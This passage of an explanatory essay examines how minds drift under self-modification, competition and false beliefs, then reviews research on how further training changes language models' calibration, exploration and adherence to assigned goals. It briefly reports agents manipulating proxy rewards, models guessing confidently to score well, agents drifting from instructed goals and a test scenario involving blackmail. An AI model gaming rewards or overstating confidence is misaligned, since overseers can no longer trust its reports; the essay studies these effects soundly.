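As before, each step scores between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the score by γ for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that no future is worth more than 10, and the agent always picks an option whose total value is within 0.01 of the best. If it can't modify itself, it never loses more than 0.01 of the value still ahead of it. If it can, it could adopt a policy that works perfectly for 66 steps and achieves nothing after that. At step 67, it would lose all 10 units of value still ahead. But at the first step,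 that loss is discounted to 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or a little under 0.01, so the agent may adopt the policy.

In general, a loss of δ from step t onwards counts as γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. An agent that tolerates an error of ε will accept it if γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε. Since nobody can lose more than everything, its expected loss from step t onwards is at most

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01, the bound grows as follows.

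| Step | Largest loss if γ = 0.9 (out of 10) | Largest loss if γ = 0.99 (out of 100) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 0.016 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 918 | 10 | 100 |

The more patient agent takes much longer to reach total loss because it gives distant harms more weight when it decides how to change itself.

This is a worst case for a simplified agent, not a forecast. It assumes the agent can adopt any policy at any time and always errs by the full margin allowed, in the most damaging way. Real mistakes would vary in size, and some would do no harm. A step also has no fixed length, so step 67 could come within a minute or after several centuries. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic models would also allow exponential losses, but they don't claim that every imperfect agent would suffer them.

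The bound is also an average over everything the agent might observe, so an unlucky agent can do worse. If some first observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance, an agent with a γ of 0.9 could adopt a policy that is useless after that observation and perfect otherwise. It would lose 9 units in the bad case, but only 0.009 on average.

How much this matters depends on why the mind discounts the future. If it really cares less about later steps, it has lost at most 0.01 by its own standard. But it might discount only because planning far ahead takes too much calculation. Then a mind that loved learning could accept a slightly more convenient memory upgrade now that would destroy its interest in anything new 70 steps later. It would eventually lose something it cared about just as much as its present learning.

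Regular checks could help a great deal. Suppose that every ten steps something restored the mind's original way of choosing, bringing it back within 0.01 of the best each time. With a γ of 0.9, the bound would never rise above 0.026. But somebody would have to restore it, and the altered mind may not want that. Knowing that it makes mistakes wouldn't necessarily protect the mind, because it could make the same kind of mistake when deciding how careful to be.

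### Errors that stay the same size

Mistaken knowledge, by contrast, can be passed on without the error growing. If a baker's scales make every loaf slightly too small and she hands them on to her successor, the loaves will still be too small in fifty years, but no smaller than they are now. Likewise, an agent that chooses perfectly by its own judgment won't adopt a policy that looks worse to it, so modifying itself doesn't add to its original error.

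Losses that stay fixed can still be large, however. If the agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most

2ε / (1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. If instead its probability for what it will observe next is wrong by up to 0.01, the corresponding bound is

2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which comes to about 1.7 out of 10. And if γ is 0.99, it comes to 99.5 out of 100. A patient mind makes long plans, and a 1% chance of going wrong at each step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps without an error.

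Too little concern for the future could directly discourage learning. Suppose a course of study reduces a mind's reward by 1 unit now and raises it by 3 units 20 steps later. A mind with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 values the later gain at about 2.5 units and enrols, while one with a γ of 0.9 values it at less than 0.4 and declines. The second mind will turn down every similar course, but it won't become more impatient over time.

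Drift that grows over time is therefore more likely to come from careless choices about what to become than from false beliefs. A mind with badly inaccurate beliefs could be a poor forecaster from the start and never get better or worse.

### When better concepts unsettle a goal

A mind can also find that its goal no longer makes sense, even though it has made no mistake. The models above avoid this problem because their utility functions score actions and observations, which stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. But people usually want things in the world, and they describe those things using the concepts they have.

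de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep some region of space at a particular temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not mention them at all. It now has to work out what it wanted. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is its stock of ideas about what exists and what states the world can be in.

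He looked for a way to translate a goal from an old model into a new one, based on how each model behaves rather than on its labels. With a good translation, you could take a situation in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict there what an action would do, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the right answer. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should lead the agent to expect the same observations.

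De Blanc's test case was an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that there are five places. De Blanc's program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

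That is the natural answer, but de Blanc admits that another is possible, at a stretch. In the old corridor, the right-hand end was also the fourth place from the left. In the new one, these are different places, and the original goal doesn't specify which one matters. The translation works less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place, the same translation would give a value of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle one, so the agent would also partly want to stand somewhere it hadn't known existed.

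De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and takes too much calculation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's senses and available actions stay the same. An enhanced human who gained a magnetic sense would break that assumption, because her old model made no predictions about magnetic sensations for the new one to match.

### What understanding would become

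Suppose a mind values understanding the world for its own sake. At first, the mind understands a thing when it can say what the thing is made of, what caused it and what it will do next. The mind can usually find a short explanation that covers all three, so it has no reason to ask which of them it wants.

Now suppose that after a large upgrade, the mind's best model of the world is an enormous set of numbers in which nothing corresponds to an object or a cause. The model predicts everything the mind can check, but the mind can't find a shorter version. If by understanding the mind meant prediction, it has finished. If it meant finding patterns that compress what it has seen, it should keep looking. If it meant knowing why things happen, it might work on the question for a very long time, or decide that the question was confused, as people did when they stopped asking what the Earth rests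 on.

All three minds could truthfully say that they had kept their love of understanding, but observers who shared the old concepts would find only some of them curious. This complicates any plan to make a machine safe or interesting by giving it the mission of understanding the universe, because the mission would have to survive changes in what the machine meant by understanding.

Predictive accuracy is easier to preserve, because a Brier score needs only a stated probability and an outcome. A mind can keep scoring forecasts of its own observations however much its theory of physics changes. But the prediction-seeking agent used a delusion box to satisfy just such a goal about its observations. De Blanc similarly rejects goals of this kind for artificial agents, because an agent may manipulate a reward signal that is only a proxy for what its makers care about. A goal about the outside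 world largely avoids this problem, but it has to be translated into new terms whenever the mind's idea of the world changes.

People seem to manage smaller versions of this. Someone who learns that the Sun doesn't literally rise can keep getting up early to watch the sunrise. De Blanc suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values, which might help with building machines. It is hard to know how far the comparison extends, because human concepts have usually changed slowly, while people kept the same senses, bodies and friends.

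### Competition between minds

So far, the change has happened inside one mind. Selection can change what most minds want even if every individual stays the same.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that evolution won't necessarily keep producing minds whose lives we would consider worthwhile. People enjoy art, humour, play and scientific discovery because of abilities and preferences that were useful to their ancestors, or came along with something useful. In a future economy of minds that run as software and can copy themselves, the same activities might waste resources. Some of them may have helped our ancestors show off their abilities, but future minds may have more efficient ways to prove what they can do.

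Bostrom describes two ways this could go badly. Minds might outsource one task after another, such as arithmetic or conversation, to specialised programs, until the most competitive arrangement was a collection of services that contained nothing resembling a person. Or the minds might remain whole but do nothing except work, because those that spent time on anything else fell behind.

A small disadvantage in growth would be enough to make curiosity rare. Suppose two groups of minds start with equal numbers. One reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a little on investigating questions of no practical use and grows by 9%. Even if none of its members changes her mind about anything, the curious group falls to 29% of the population after a century and 1% after about 500 years.

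The curious group also grows more than 5,000-fold in that first century, so it can become a minority without dying out. It would shrink only if the two groups competed for something limited, such as land or energy. Even a small surviving group could preserve curiosity for a very long time, as long as its neighbours left it enough to live on.

A patient mind might avoid the disadvantage. It could love knowledge for its own sake but put all its resources into growth, leaving questions with no practical use for later. Selection wouldn't remove that love, because loving knowledge wouldn't slow the mind's growth. But if the competition never ended, an enormous population of minds would keep postponing these questions, and would never pursue the discovery they loved for pleasure.

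A mind that refuses every edit to its curiosity can still be outnumbered by minds that accept one, so protecting one's own goals doesn't solve the problem. Bostrom thinks that under some conditions only global coordination could prevent the worst outcomes, by changing which kinds of mind do well. For example, a world authority could tax growth and pay for activities that competition would otherwise eliminate. It would have to be powerful enough to stop anyone from opting out, and many people would find that much power alarming.

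### When false beliefs help a mind survive

One might expect competition to favor accurate beliefs much more than curiosity, since a mind that is wrong about the location of a cliff is unlikely to survive. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, start from the presumption that accurate beliefs are favored and look for exceptions. They seek false beliefs that evolution has made people prone to form and that themselves help the believer. This excludes lucky mistakes, such as getting a flight's time wrong and missing a plane that crashes.

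The most obvious candidates involve errors that aren't equally harmful. Suppose a berry is worth 1 to an animal if it is safe and −99 if it is poisonous. If the chance of poison is p, eating the berry is worth

(1 − p) − 99p = 1 − 100p,

so the animal should eat it only if p is below 1%. An animal that treats every unfamiliar berry as poisonous may therefore outlive one that eats anything that is probably safe.

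But it doesn't need a false belief to do this. If the true chance of poison is 5%, an animal that knows this will also leave the berry alone, because eating it is worth −4 on average. McKay and Dennett make this point about crossing a road. People look both ways even when they are nearly sure that nothing is coming, and they believe only that something might be.

Accuracy is also more useful when circumstances change. If the animal is starving, a safe berry might be worth 50, and the expected value of eating a berry would be 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 99, or about 43. The accurate animal now eats, while an animal that is certain the berry is poisonous goes hungry. So a mind that can calculate what to do with a 5% risk needs convenient errors much less than a mind that reacts directly to whatever it believes.

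Exaggeration also tends to stop working once a mind can check where it comes from. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead at night, without its owner's knowledge, to give her extra time. Once she finds out, she will subtract the ten minutes. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down similarly blunder about at first but adjust within days. A part of the brain that always exaggerated could keep its influence only if the rest of the brain had no record of how reliable it had been or couldn't adjust for it. An upgrade that improved a mind's knowledge of itself would therefore tend to remove such biases, even if nobody intended it to.

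McKay and Dennett reject several other candidates, including delusions and religious beliefs, mostly because the evidence is inconclusive or the belief looks like a side effect of something useful. They accept only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself and the people one loves. In one study they cite, 86% of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. These parents were also more satisfied with parenthood, which might make them better parents.

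Their most striking evidence comes from a study of men with AIDS in the late 1980s, when the disease killed most patients fairly quickly. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low, even after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and several other factors. Hopeful beliefs might have protected the men by reducing the harm stress does to the body. But the study was observational, and some of the men may have been realistic because they could tell they were sicker than the researchers' measurements showed.

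Wilson and Lynn (2010) think the case for positive illusions is weak, but they don't conclude that evolution favours the truth. They think useful belief systems depend heavily on false beliefs, and that McKay and Dennett underestimate how common such beliefs are. McKay and Dennett hold that accurate beliefs are more useful in most circumstances.

McKay and Dennett also point out that a useful false belief isn't useful because it is false. In research by Carol Dweck and colleagues, students who thought that intelligence could grow worked harder and got better grades, and teaching students this view improved their results. The belief would presumably have motivated them whether or not it was true. Evolution may therefore favour optimism on subjects where confidence helps and experience is unlikely to contradict it, but not wild overconfidence, which would tend to get people killed.

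For an upgraded mind, these benefits depend a lot on how it is built. If it could summon effort or calm its body at will, it wouldn't need false beliefs to get the same effect. But if its motivation still depended on its hopes, it might do better with somewhat inflated ones.

### Believing your own lies

A false belief can also be useful if it helps an animal deceive others. In his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers argued that if animals often deceive one another, selection will make them good at spotting deception. Selection should then favour some self-deception, because liars who know the truth may give themselves away. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) developed the idea and added that deceiving other people takes less mental effort if you believe what you are telling them.

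Suppose a horse dealer gains 100 if a buyer believes an exaggeration and loses 100 if the buyer sees through it. A dealer who knows he is lying is caught 60% of the time and loses 20 on average. One who believes the exaggeration himself is caught only 20% of the time and gains 60 on average. He will make some bad decisions about his own horses, but he still comes out ahead of an honest dealer if those decisions cost him less than 60 per sale.

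Believing your own lie would sometimes do more harm than good. If you lie about where the food is and believe the lie, you can't go and eat it. McKay and Dennett report this objection from the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, among others. One answer is that part of the mind might keep the truth while another part believes the lie. In *Reflections on self-deception*, their 2011 reply to critics, von Hippel and Trivers discuss whether self-deception requires this split.

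There was little direct evidence for the theory when McKay and Dennett wrote. They mention a preliminary study in which strangers met briefly, then played anonymous games where each could cooperate with or betray the other. Afterwards, players could choose one game in which to double the stakes. They were less likely to choose a game with someone who scored high on self-deception, the opposite of what you would expect if self-deception made people more convincing.

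In *Protesting too much* (2011), McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral discomfort of deceiving people and whether others find self-deceivers credible. They suggest that some self-deception is a signal to oneself. A man who repeats every morning that he is a success may be trying to give himself evidence of it, without ever quite believing it. That would explain why such statements can sound like rituals, and would mean that his beliefs are more accurate than his words.

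Harnad (2011), in *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, asks why an unconscious robot built only to survive and reproduce would bother to misinform itself. A robot that could lie without giving itself away would have no need to. But rivals might be able to read its stored beliefs, and then holding a false belief would deceive them better than lying. This would work only if the rivals couldn't also see how the robot came to hold the belief. Minds would therefore gain little from deceiving themselves if they could inspect one another completely or hide their beliefs completely, and the pressure towards error would be strongest when they could see only part of one another's thinking.

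### When curiosity pays for itself

Competition could also preserve curiosity where the benefits of exploring outweigh the resources it uses. In his comment on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Gwern Branwen says that this requires novelty, memory, a way to act on what you learn, and enough life left to make the effort worthwhile. Plants can't do much with a discovery and show no curiosity. Young animals have longer to use what they learn than old ones, and they are more curious.

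A very long life appears to satisfy the last condition easily, but the calculation changes if minds can copy what they know. A kitten has to play at hunting, and stays clumsy at it for months, because nobody can put an adult cat's brain into its skull and cat genes can't carry everything its mother learned. Branwen compares the kitten with a robot cat that starts with a fully trained brain. If the robot has practised with many slightly different simulated bodies, it might adjust to its own within seconds or minutes and would never need to play.

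Copying also reduces the average time each robot spends learning. If one robot takes 1,000 hours to learn a skill and passes it to a million others, the average is less than four seconds of practice per robot. No individual has to live long enough to make 1,000 hours of practice worthwhile, so selection does not favour an urge to practise in every robot.

### Exploration without a curious individual

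A population of copies could still explore, and Branwen suggests that the best way to do so might look like the opposite of curiosity. Suppose the copies use their pooled experience to assign a 70% probability to one theory about where to find ore and 30% to another. The population could send out 700 copies that act as though the first theory is certain and 300 that act as though the second is. None of them looks for evidence or considers changing its mind. Each follows its theory until it succeeds or is destroyed, and its experience is added to the pool. The population then revises its probabilities and sends out the next group in different proportions.

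Researchers call this kind of procedure posterior sampling. It tries promising theories often and unlikely ones occasionally, and it stops trying a theory once the evidence has ruled it out. A single curious agent might do much the same by moving from one theory to another, but the copies can try different theories at the same time, without any of them wanting to learn.

Accuracy can belong to the population in the same way. If the 70% is well calibrated, the shared forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. The individual copies are wildly overconfident. When the first theory is true, 30% of them are completely wrong, and when it is false, 70% are, so the average copy's expected penalty is

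0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42,

which is exactly twice as high. Someone who interviewed the copies one at a time would conclude that this kind of mind had stopped caring about both evidence and truth. Someone who watched the population for a year would see it learn quickly.

Whether the population as a whole is curious depends on what controls it. If the system that assigns the theories only wants ore, it will stop exploring once it has found enough. But it could also value discovery for its own sake and send its closed-minded copies to investigate things unrelated to ore.

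One weakness of the arrangement is that the copies may share a blind spot. If they all give the right theory zero probability, none of them will test it, and a stubborn outsider with unusual ideas might help more than another thousand copies. Copies that compete also have a reason to let others take the risks and then use the results. If the copies that do this multiply fastest, exploration will dwindle. A central controller could prevent this by deciding which copies to make. Enhanced humans who wanted to share their memories would find the arrangement harder to adopt, since few people would agree to spend their lives on a theory that everyone thought was probably wrong.

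Sharing also has to be fast. A copy on its way to another star might wait years for an answer from home, and it would have to deal with whatever it found before the answer arrived. A copy built only to follow one theory would keep following it. Among minds this far apart, an individual that noticed surprises and investigated them would again have an advantage.

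## What further training does to calibration and exploration in AI models

Language models give researchers a rough substitute for comparing a human mind before and after a radical upgrade, which nobody can do. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems, which usually makes it much more useful. By comparing copies from before and after the further training, researchers can see how it affected the accuracy of the model's confidence and the variety of approaches it tries.

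These results only partly test what would happen to an advanced mind. A model doesn't choose its own training, so we can't infer from them whether a mind that could edit itself would choose to stay accurate or curious. They do show that outside pressure can change both kinds of behaviour, sometimes within a few hundred training steps.

### Why predicting text rewards calibration

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model goes through an enormous collection of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its penalty for each prediction is the surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Developers adjust the model to reduce the average penalty.

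Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose the word after a certain phrase is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.88 bits. If it gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 instead, its average penalty rises to 1.10 bits, because the penalty for each "coffee" is much larger.

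*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple argument that pretraining should produce calibration. If a model gives too much probability to the statements it treats as likely, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would reduce its training loss, so continued pretraining should make that correction. Once no such correction helps, the total probability the model gives to those statements must be about right. This is weaker than full calibration, because the model could still be too confident about some of them and not confident enough about others.

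The model predicts text, though, and text can be wrong. If most writers repeat a myth, a well-trained model will give the myth a high probability. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a calibrated model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict text badly.

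A model in pretraining also can't choose its text and has to predict whatever its developers give it. The prediction-seeking agent, by contrast, could use its delusion box to make its observations trivially easy to predict.

### Calibration before and after

The best-known example of calibration getting worse comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from a test that covers 57 subjects, and compared the probabilities it gave the options with how often those options were right. The two matched closely after pretraining, but much less closely after further training. The further training did not make GPT-4's answers worse, since the versions before and after it did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of professional and academic exams.

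It had not made GPT-4 less truthful in general. On a test of common misconceptions, the further training greatly improved its answers.

More recent work suggests that the effect depends on the kind of further training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models were calibrated about the meaning of their answers, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. Pretrained models, even small ones, were very well calibrated. The paper also compared three versions of the model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version trained further on example responses were both better calibrated than a third version, which developers had also trained to favour preferred responses over rejected ones.

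Training on example responses uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, so it continues to reward honest probabilities. Training on preferences instead rewards the responses people prefer. If people prefer confident responses to hesitant ones, for example, the model will become more confident whether or not it is right more often.

Nakkiran and colleagues also found that reasoning at length before answering can stop a model from being calibrated. In their theory, a model is calibrated when it can predict how likely each possible answer is before it starts writing. This is harder when the answer depends on several paragraphs of reasoning.

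*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that, in models that handle images as well as text, further training improved calibration more often than it harmed it.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models confidently give false answers partly because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guesses will, on average, outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

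Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to tell the model what the penalty is. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, guessing earns

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

points on average. This is positive only if p is above 0.9, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

Earlier studies found signals in models' internal activity that predict whether an answer is accurate. Further training might leave a model's estimates of its accuracy mostly intact while making its answers sound more certain than those estimates justify.

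### Adding calibration to the reward

Developers can also reward calibration directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. For questions with definite answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted its Brier penalty:

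reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In general, an honest model earns p² on average, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

Training must also reward correct answers, because a model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Like the agent with the delusion box, it would have made its own prediction easy.

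The type of penalty matters too. If the researchers had used a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average (using natural logarithms). A deliberate mistake with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. With the Brier penalty, honest answers never earn less than 0 on average, so the model gains nothing from deliberate mistakes.

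Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets of questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

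| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced calibration error on the similar questions from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was right more often. The model still got 37% of those questions wrong, and 46% of the unfamiliar ones, so its calibration errors were what you would expect if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

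The pretrained model's large errors don't contradict the GPT-4 result. OpenAI looked at the probabilities GPT-4 gave to each option, whereas Damani and colleagues asked their model to state its confidence. A model can give sensible probabilities to the options and still state its confidence inaccurately.

When the researchers trained the model on 15,000 maths problems instead, adding the calibration reward cut calibration error on maths tests from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no loss of accuracy. Telling the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, reducing its calibration error on the original task from 0.37 to 0.34.

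After training, the model's calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. The experiment doesn't show that the model came to care about calibration.

### How training reduces variety

Reinforcement learning can also reduce exploration. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. This reduces exploration when the model's usual approach scores above average, because the model then uses that approach even more often. But when a rare approach succeeds where the others fail, training makes it more common, and the model's attempts become more varied.

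Successes with the usual approach tend to have the larger effect. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured variety by the entropy of the model's next token, which is zero if the model always continues in the same way. Entropy fell sharply early in training unless developers intervened. According to Leon Ericsson's 2025 summary of the paper, the eleven models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gains after about a twelfth of the training.

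Cui and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

R = −a × eᴴ + b,

where R is the model's score, H is its entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. Suppose that a is 0.3 and b is 1. A model with an entropy of 0.6 scores 0.45, and reducing its entropy to 0.1 raises the score to 0.67. But even with no entropy left it can't score more than 0.7. The model seems to be trading variety for performance, and it stops improving when it runs out of variety.

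*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same thing happening to an agent trained to search for information, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent is a good example of how rewarding success can reduce the exploration needed to succeed.

Developers can prevent much of this. Cui and colleagues limited training's effect on the tokens that reduced entropy most. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the training software, reports that one version of this method kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary training did. Average scores on seven maths tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion.

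### Is the trade necessary?

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that a model can improve without losing variety in its outputs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model and added a reward for entropy whenever it fell below its original level. The model kept improving on problems from a difficult mathematics competition and overtook a model trained without the extra reward, which had improved quickly and then levelled off.

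A small change to the training method can reverse the trend. The method limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, rare tokens that had led to success could gain more probability, and entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. So the loss of variety depends partly on a setting that developers choose, and isn't an inevitable result of becoming more capable.

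Entropy also generally fell further when the training problems were less varied. Yet a model trained on about 600 problems scored about as well as one trained on 17,000, so a developer who looked only at the scores might see little reason to use a more varied set.

In this model, at least, reinforcement learning reduced both variety and calibration. Before the training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. Afterwards, it gave higher probabilities to both, and the gap narrowed. The effect was stronger when Jin and colleagues trained the model to lose entropy faster, and weaker when they rewarded it for keeping entropy.

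But more entropy isn't always better. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), too much randomness can obscure the signal a model should learn from, and raising the upper limit prevents the collapse but doesn't stop progress from stalling later. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the resulting model solved 71% of the problems on a standard maths test.

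The same paper shows that a method's results in one model may not carry over to another. One of the methods that Cui and colleagues proposed produced the highest average score among models with 3 billion parameters. When they used it on a model with 7 billion, accuracy on the maths test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

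A model with low entropy may still be able to solve just as many problems, since it might only have stopped trying approaches that never work. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problems they solved at least once.

Models can rank very differently when they get many attempts at each problem instead of one. Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and further training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45% of them on average, against 5.5% for the pretrained model. With 256 attempts at each, the trained model solves only half, while the pretrained model solves about 96% on average.

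Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The models with reinforcement learning did better when they had only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one maths test with 128 attempts per problem, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than the same model after reinforcement learning.

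A model might reach the right answer by luck with enough attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one test, the pretrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model had one for 23. Luck therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the result.

The same paper reports that when the trained model's output was made random enough to match the original model's entropy, it solved slightly more problems with many attempts, but still fewer than the original. Lost entropy therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

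*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why a model might have trouble going beyond its original range. The model learns only from its own attempts, so if none of them solves a problem, it has no success to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts during training, it has less than a 1% chance of finding a solution to reinforce. The paper argues that a curriculum, which sets the order of the training problems, can help the model get beyond that range.

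Learning from others can help too. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than the pretrained version, however many attempts they allowed. This fits Branwen's suggestion that an AI could explore little itself if it can learn from what others have tried.

Yue and colleagues tested the methods of early 2025, mostly on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. They point out that programs have used it to discover new strategies in games such as Go. Later systems with better exploration could behave very differently.

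### Exploring when nothing requires it

A model can solve a maths problem in an unusual way without being curious about it. Pan, Xie and Wilson came a little closer to testing curiosity in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (2025), in which models played Little Alchemy 2, a game where players combine elements, such as water and fire, to discover new ones. OpenAI's o1 did better than humans, but most of the models did worse. The weaker models mainly chose combinations they were uncertain about, while people also considered which elements might lead to many further discoveries.

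But discovering elements was the point of the game, so a model could do well without any interest in discovery for its own sake. A stricter test would resemble the experiment in which Caltech students spent tokens on the answers to trivia questions. An agent would come across information unrelated to its task, and looking at it would use a little of the agent's time or budget. Nobody would have told the agent to investigate.

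Even if the agent looked, it would be hard to tell why. Language models learn from text by and about curious people, so the agent might open a mysterious file because characters in stories usually do. Researchers could check whether it still looked without the story-like details, and whether it used what it learned. They would also need to repeat the test after further training, since a habit learned from text might disappear once developers began rewarding speed.

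### Keeping an assigned goal

A model's behaviour can also change after training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal in their instructions, then put them in situations that pushed them towards competing goals. All the models drifted to some extent. The most reliable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The models became more likely to repeat earlier patterns as the text got longer, and this tendency was associated with drift.

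This differs from the value drift that might happen to an enhanced human over centuries, because the researchers assigned the goal, and an agent can stop following an instruction without changing what it values, if it values anything. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can lose track of a goal with no change to its parameters. If an assistant has instructions to check every claim but its context contains a long record of it accepting claims unchecked, it may continue that pattern.

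### Language models as predictors

Some writers on AI think that language models are still basically predictors after further training. On this view, a model writes whatever best fits its picture of the situation, and it acts by predicting its own actions. If someone picks up a glass of water whenever she predicts that she will, her prediction works as a decision. A goal is then something she expects to happen, but only because of what she will do.

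This idea is close to predictive processing, which tries to explain human action in the same way. The idea could also explain why a model might misbehave in a test it has classified as artificial. If the test reads like a story in which the assistant is about to blackmail someone, blackmail may be the most plausible next event.

However, training a model to reduce prediction error does not necessarily give it that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet many use contraception. Reinforcement learning also replaces prediction error with a different standard. The model that Damani and colleagues trained only to give right answers seems to have claimed certainty about nearly all its answers, even though more than a third were wrong, so if its goal was to minimise error about its own answers, it did so very poorly.

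It becomes hard to say what evidence would count against the theory if defenders can treat every overconfident answer as an accurate prediction of what an overconfident assistant would write. Sun and Firestone made much the same complaint about predictive processing.

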